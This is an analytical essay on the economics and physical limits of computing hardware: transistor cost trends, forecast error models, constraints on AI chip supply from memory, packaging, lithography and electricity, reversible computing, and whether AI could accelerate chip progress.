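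The same demand made expensive factories affordable for the few companies that still build them. Hutcheson describes Moore's law as a loop in which lower prices create new demand. Since the cost per transistor stopped falling, the loop has depended instead on AI companies that will pay more for each transistor because they can earn more from it.

### How well the trends forecast

Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost in year t,

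y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks add up, so a bad year sets the whole future path back. To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average change over the past m years and multiplies it by τ. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ² / m term comes from estimating the trend from only m years of data. Beyond m years ahead, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

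Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors on the records of 53 technologies. Starting from each past year, they used six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They matched the errors well by letting 63 percent of each year's shock carry over into the next year.

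For transistors, K is 0.24 and the record contains 37 yearly changes, which gives the errors below.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.4-fold |

A forecaster using these figures would have expected cost per transistor to fall about 1,800-fold from 2011 to 2026. If the cost stayed flat, as Shah's figures suggest, that forecast is off by about five typical errors on the logarithmic scale, which is practically impossible under the model. Even if the cost fell by about 17 percent a year, the slower rate that IEEE Spectrum reported for the decade before 2015, the total fall would be only 18-fold and the forecast would be off by almost two typical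 errors. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, but here the older years made the forecast worse.

Disks are a milder case. With K at 0.32 and 19 yearly changes, the model's typical error 11 years ahead is a factor of 6.7. Kryder and Kim's 2009 forecast of a dollar per terabyte in 2020 was wrong by a factor of 15. That is 1.4 typical errors on a log scale, so an error of that size was within the model's plausible range.

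The model's forecasts for transistors are overconfident because it has no term for a source of gains that runs out. Farmer and Lafond noticed that progress tended to be slightly slower than they forecast more than 11 years ahead, though they had less data at that range. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because cost had not fallen significantly over the whole record, which nobody making a forecast at the time could have known.

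Nagy and colleagues compared forecasts from Moore's law, in which cost falls with time, and Wright's law, in which it falls with cumulative production. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. For all the formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percentage points a year. The choice of formula affected the error about a tenth as much as the choice of technology, because production had grown so steadily that both formulas gave nearly the same answer. The forecasts from Wright's law also had an advantage because they were made with actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict first.

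Baumgärtner and Farmer say it is still unclear which method is best. The two formulas will give different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. If AI companies stopped buying more chips each year, Wright's law would predict that cost falls more slowly, while Moore's would predict no change in the rate.

They also show why it helps to forecast the parts of a product separately. Wind turbines became about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall, so they expect the price of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Similarly, an AI chip's arithmetic keeps getting cheaper while its memory doesn't, so memory takes a growing share of the cost and eventually determines how fast the chip's price can fall. Extrapolating the price of the whole chip would not show this until late.

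### Who called the end of Moore's law

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law are hard to judge because people meant different things by the term. Moore wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that it had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on semi-log paper.

Predictions in the 1990s that Moore's law would soon end were too early on both density and cost. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* recounts that Scientific American asked Hutcheson and his father in the mid-1990s to argue that the law would continue, which it did. The industry's 1999 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further scaling by 2005, but the 2001 edition, quoted in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, reported that progress was accelerating. Density kept rising past 2005,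 but voltage and clock speed stalled at about that time, so the date was roughly right for speed and energy.

Forecasts about cost were more accurate. Or-Bach's 2012 claim has mostly held up for companies that buy from foundries, and Hutcheson reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Chris Mack, a lithography expert, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that people might look back on that year as the time transistors started getting more expensive. He seems to have been right about the direction, but costs probably stayed flat for years before rising. His bet on the future of EUV lithography ended in a draw.

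The last roadmap forecast that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense by 2021, but that Moore's law would continue because chipmakers would stack transistors in layers. MIT Technology Review took the first forecast to mean that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt", and reported that Intel had suggested at about the same time that silicon transistors could shrink for only five more years. Transistors kept shrinking for longer than the roadmap or Intel had suggested, and TSMC began making denser N2 chips in late 2025. But the roadmap's warning was about economics, and it fits the cost of transistors much better than their density.

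## How far the supply of computing can grow

By the end of 2025 the world had bought AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s, and the capacity sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. That pace probably can't last until 2030. Shortages of memory and chip packaging already limit it, and in about 2028 sustaining it would take more electricity than the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects all data centres will use in 2030. After that, growth would depend mostly on efficiency, which can keep improving with today's transistor technology until some time in the 2040s.

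### How much AI computing exists

Chips have to be installed before they can be used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Stanford's AI Index gives 17.1 million for early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Epoch AI's counts compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

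The computing capacity sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 took off, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. If the total stock grew at that rate through 2026, it would end the year at about 52 million H100-equivalents. The same analysis found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, so the hardware's useful output rose much faster than its peak speed.

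The nine-month doubling applies to computing capacity, which grows faster than the number of chips because each new chip computes more than the last. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues apply it to the number of chips, forecasting about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, up from 20 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the number of chips has to grow only 1.56-fold a year for capacity to grow 2.5-fold, and it would reach about 76 million by the end of 2028.

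Capacity equals spending times price-performance, so its growth can be split between the two. The last column gives the share of capacity doublings that came from higher spending.

| Basis | Spending, growth per year | Price-performance, growth per year | Capacity, growth per year | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' budgets and the long-run price trend | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 67% |
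| The same budgets and the 2023–25 price trend | 1.7-fold | 1.49-fold | 2.5-fold | 57% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 70% |

About three fifths to two thirds of the growth therefore depends on buyers spending more each year. If spending stayed level, new capacity would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 a year.

Spending on AI chips and data centres can't keep rising this fast for long. Epoch AI expects it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. If it is $1 trillion in 2027 and keeps growing 70 percent a year, it will reach $4.9 trillion in 2030.

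The largest AI developers can increase their computing faster than the industry for a while by taking a bigger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the running capacity at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry's spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if price-performance kept improving at its recent rate. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

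### What limits output until about 2030

An AI chip needs logic dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. TSMC's main packaging method is CoWoS. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each went to the four largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Input | Share used by the four designers | Recent or planned growth in supply |
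|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | sales from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | from about 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month during 2025 |
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nanometres | about 12% | ASML plans 30% more machine-building capacity a year |

AI companies already use nearly all the memory stacks and packaging, so they can get more only when suppliers expand. Packaging capacity grew 1.9-fold in 2025, while the AI computing capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Much of the difference came from better chips, which fit more computing into each package.

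Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) suggests that memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. According to Bits&Chips, SK Hynix and Micron have said it will last until 2028 or even 2030. Both companies sell memory under long contracts and benefit if customers expect scarcity, so the 2030 date deserves some scepticism.

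Logic wafers leave more room for growth. AI chips used 12 percent of them in 2025, and AI companies could outbid makers of phones and laptops for the rest, but that room will run out too. Rubin does a little over four times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 on each square millimetre of logic silicon, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. For capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, AI chips would need about 1.8 times as many wafers each year. If the total supply of wafers grew 30 percent a year, AI chips' share would reach half by about 2030 and all of it by about 2032.

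Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, report that ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, has promised to expand by 30 percent in each of the next two years. The number of machines in use will probably grow more slowly, because each year's new machines add to a larger number already installed.

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after a customer orders it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. TNW concludes that ASML's deliveries ultimately set the pace of data-centre construction. That wasn't yet true in 2025, when AI chips took only an eighth of advanced wafers, but it could become true around 2030.

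Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) mentions a change that could raise output on High-NA machines by 40 percent. The change is presumably the move to larger masks, which ASML and TSMC don't expect to use in production before 2033.

Supply is limited partly because chipmakers, after past gluts, fear building too much. Elon Musk complained that they are comfortable expanding at a rate "much less than we would like". CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) also blames chipmakers' forecasts, which demand has outpaced, but adds that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A chipmaker that decided in 2027 to expand faster would still add little capacity before 2029.

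Electricity is the other constraint. AI data centres could draw about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025. Epoch AI gives two inconsistent estimates of how fast the energy efficiency of leading chips is growing, about 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29 percent a year. At these rates, if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the power it needs will grow 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year, reaching 540 to 810 gigawatts by late 2030.

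The IEA projects that all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. Data centres seldom run at full capacity, but even at two thirds of capacity, AI would need 360 to 540 gigawatts. AI alone would pass the IEA's figure for all data centres in 2028.

The IEA bases its projection on governments' stated policies, and AI companies are planning for far more. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. But delays in connecting data centres to the grid are already slowing construction. The nine-month doubling time will most likely lengthen before 2030, even if power supply exceeds the IEA's projection.

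### What 1,000 terawatt-hours can compute

A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 terawatt-hours a year is

10¹⁵ watt-hours / 8,760 hours = 1.14 × 10¹¹ watts, or 114 gigawatts

Multiplying this by energy efficiency gives the computing it can support. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, and the central estimate by Ho and colleagues puts the CMOS limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴, so

114 gigawatts × 1.4 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²³ operations per second

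114 gigawatts × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ = 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations per second

These figures hold only if every watt reaches a chip. Epoch AI says an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. In the Stanford figures, chips account for 11.8 of the 29.6 gigawatts, or 40 percent.

| Share of power that reaches the chips | At H100 efficiency | At the CMOS limit |
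|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 × 10²³ per second (160 million H100s) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ per second (33 billion H100s) |
| 50% | 8.0 × 10²² (80 million) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ (17 billion) |
| 40% | 6.4 × 10²² (65 million) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ (13 billion) |

At the H100's efficiency, 1,000 terawatt-hours would support only slightly more AI computing than the world will probably own by the end of 2026, and the IEA's figure also includes every other kind of data centre. Newer chips are more efficient, especially in 8-bit arithmetic. If the power supply is fixed, computing capacity can grow only as fast as efficiency, which has recently doubled every 2.3 to 2.7 years. A developer used to doubling capacity every nine months would wait about three times as long for each doubling.

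Once chips reach the CMOS limit, twice as much computing will take twice as much power. The central estimate, and therefore the right-hand column, could be five times too high or too low. If efficiency gets no further than the level in the industry's roadmap for 2037, about 11 times the H100's, the whole 114 gigawatts would support the equivalent of about 1.8 billion H100s.

Computing could in principle use far more energy than it does now. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a rough estimate from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought assumed that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and could increase that share 100-fold. It estimated that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together, these increases would let the energy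 used by AI chips grow about 300,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's output in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

AI data centres have already used part of the first factor. If their 29.6 gigawatts ran at full power all year, they would use 259 terawatt-hours, or about 0.9 percent of the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours the world generates annually. Reaching 10 to 30 percent would take a 12- to 35-fold increase. The 3,000-fold factor is also an upper limit with no date attached, since somebody would have to build the solar farms.

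### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing is the best-known way to get below the CMOS limit while still using digital logic. One way it saves energy is by not erasing bits, since Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy that must be dissipated for each bit erased. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves two of them unchanged and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the gate keeps both inputs, running it a second time restores the original state.

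Keeping the inputs fills the memory with leftover data. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can solve this by copying out its answer and then running all its steps backwards, which returns the leftover data to its starting values without erasing it. This roughly doubles the number of steps.

The other saving matters more today, because real chips lose far more energy than Landauer's minimum. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly, and the charging alone wastes half of CV². If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss in charging is about

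(RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the circuit. A rise ten times as slow wastes a tenth as much. The chip then has to recover the charge instead of dumping it, which a resonator does by passing energy back and forth, much as a pendulum does. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

The British startup Vaire has built the most prominent recent test of chips that reuse energy. In May 2025 the company said its new components could halve the electricity that many computations need, but nobody had independently verified this (Kahn, 2025, in Fortune). Its test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

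Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives figures that reconcile the two claims. Ice River had an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 on a simple array of capacitors but 1.41 on an adder, which performs actual logic. A factor of 1.0 means no saving. If the factor is the ordinary energy use divided by the chip's, the savings are 44 percent for the array and 29 percent for the adder.

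A 30 percent saving is about what one new process node provides when the voltage stays fixed. Ice River uses a 22-nanometre process, several nodes behind current AI chips, and runs at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of the H100's clock speed. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic on its first chip simple and put more effort into the resonator. The second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. Vaire says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but it hasn't yet shown a processor that does useful work.

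Even a good reversible chip would need more silicon. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use fourfold, so twice as many chips would do the same work for half the power. This agrees with the formula if she meant energy per second, since the chip does half as many operations and gentler charging halves the energy each one uses.

Using more chips at lower speed to save electricity is not worthwhile at current prices. Over five years, two H100s at half speed would cost $60,000 and use $1,500 of electricity, compared with $30,000 and $3,000 for one at full speed, so the same computing would cost almost twice as much. Running chips this way makes sense only where power is limited or chips are cheap. Ho and colleagues note that electricity already costs nearly as much as making the chips, before the producer's markup, so companies that design their own chips may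 find it worthwhile sooner. Before 2030, however, reversible chips would increase demand for the wafers and packaging that AI companies are already competing for.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* predicts that the efficiency of conventional computing will soon improve more slowly and that further progress will require reversible computing. The second claim is too strong, because computing inside the memory or light-based connections could also get past the CMOS limit.

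### The ultimate bounds

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest state can pass through at most

4E / h

distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. That is 6 × 10³³ steps a second for each joule. The energy here is energy the system holds, and it need not lose any of it as heat, so the bound limits speed and not energy efficiency.

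Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962 by setting E to the full energy of a piece of matter, mc², and dividing by h. It comes to 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Seth Lloyd applied the Margolus–Levitin bound to a one-kilogram computer in 2000 and got

4mc² / h = 4 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ / 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

The 17 million H100-equivalents in service in early 2026 perform about 1.7 × 10²² FP16 operations a second. Even if each operation takes a thousand elementary steps, Lloyd's theoretical one-kilogram computer would be more than 10²⁵ times as fast as all 17 million combined. To reach that speed, it would have to convert its whole mass into energy, and at a volume of one litre its temperature would be several hundred million degrees.

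Heat limits chips long before quantum mechanics does, so people planning data centres or chip factories can ignore Lloyd's bound. Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a switch that holds 100 kT of energy, the practical minimum for reliable logic, could flip up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times a second. An H100 runs at 1.8 × 10⁹ cycles a second, more than a million times slower, because faster switching would overheat it.

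### What AI forecasters assumed

AI forecasters need a much nearer-term figure, the amount of computing a developer will be able to buy in a given year. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years and level off later in the century.

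Epoch AI later built an interactive model with the same structure. It multiplies investment by hardware price-performance to get the "physical" operations available each year, then adjusts for better algorithms to get "effective" operations.

Cotra's rate has held up well, since the long-run doubling times measured later are 2.0 to 2.5 years. Over five years, her rate gives a fourfold gain and a two-year doubling gives 5.7-fold, a difference of half a doubling. The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year, enough to make up that difference in just over three months. In forecasts for the 2020s, the assumption about spending therefore mattered far more than the one about hardware. Chip rents rose in 2026, a setback that a smooth curve can't show.

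In 2022, Epoch AI projected that the speed of a single graphics processor would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations a second. It assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at about the size of an atom. The projected limit is 1.5 to 15 times the speed of the H100, which performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second.

It is too early to judge the forecast date of the plateau, but the reasoning looks sound so far. Rubin's 4.1-fold gain in FP16 speed over the H100 came from more transistors. An equal gain in FP32 would give about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is already inside the forecast range. Even if single chips stopped getting faster, total capacity could still grow, because buyers can add chips until power or money runs out.

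Forethought estimated the distance to the limits instead of the speed of approach, and gave it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Source of growth | Forethought's estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology, today's CMOS | 2 orders of magnitude | the 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| Chip technology, down to Landauer's limit | 6 | about 10 erased bits per 8-bit operation |
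| More chips, with energy from Earth | 5 | 300,000 times more power |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 14 | solar collectors in space |
| Software | 12 | AI that learns far more efficiently than people |

The estimate that chips can become six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient is too high for ordinary logic. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. At ten erasures per operation, that is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. But reliable switching needs about 144 times Landauer's minimum energy, which removes two of the six orders of magnitude. Ten erasures per operation also covers little more than the bits lost between a multiplication's inputs and its output. An ordinary multiplier erases many more bits inside its gates, so reaching ten would require largely reversible logic.

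The software figure rests on the weakest evidence. Forethought compared the roughly 10²⁴ operations used in a human lifetime of learning with the 10²⁹ it expected GPT-6 to need. It then raised its estimate of the possible gains because people study for only a small part of their lives and evolution searches blindly. Software can improve without new fabs, so if the estimate is even roughly right, AI could still improve a great deal after hardware reached a limit.

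### Could AI speed up the curves?

Forethought describes two feedback loops through which AI could increase the supply of hardware. AI systems could design better chips, which would run better AI systems, and AI and robots could build more chip factories. The analysis sets aside human obstacles, so it shows how far these loops could run but not how fast.

The case for a speed-up is that AI could quickly increase research effort fivefold. By the formula that Bloom and colleagues used, this would raise density growth from 7 percent a year back to 35 percent, provided research productivity fell no further. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Much of chip research, such as laying out circuits, simulating transistors and writing the software that keeps accelerators in use, is also done on computers.

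However, productivity would probably fall again if effort grew that fast, perhaps because researchers would be waiting for the same experiments. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip ships about 16 weeks after the fab makes its logic dies. A designer who has to test a finished chip before changing the design therefore gets at most three rounds a year, however quickly an AI system suggests the next change. Testing many variants at once helps, but each one uses wafers that the fab could otherwise sell.

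If half the time it takes to develop a process node is spent thinking and half waiting for wafers and machines, infinitely fast thinking would halve the development time. If nodes like A14 arrived every year and a half instead of every 2.9 years, density would double about every five years instead of ten, which is still much slower than Moore's 1975 forecast.

AI should help more with chip design, which can improve within an existing process and needs new masks but no new factory. AI could bring forward the tenfold gain in efficiency that Dally still expected from better designs. It couldn't repeat that gain, and the CMOS limit would also apply to its designs.

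Factories would respond last. Part of the delay comes from habits that AI or money could change. ASML's Roger Dassen thinks the company can shorten its testing without losing quality, and says customers are open to that. AI companies can also promise chipmakers more certain demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A new fab would still take at least a year and a half to start production. Even if AI began to speed up chip research noticeably in 2027, most of the extra computing would come after 2030.
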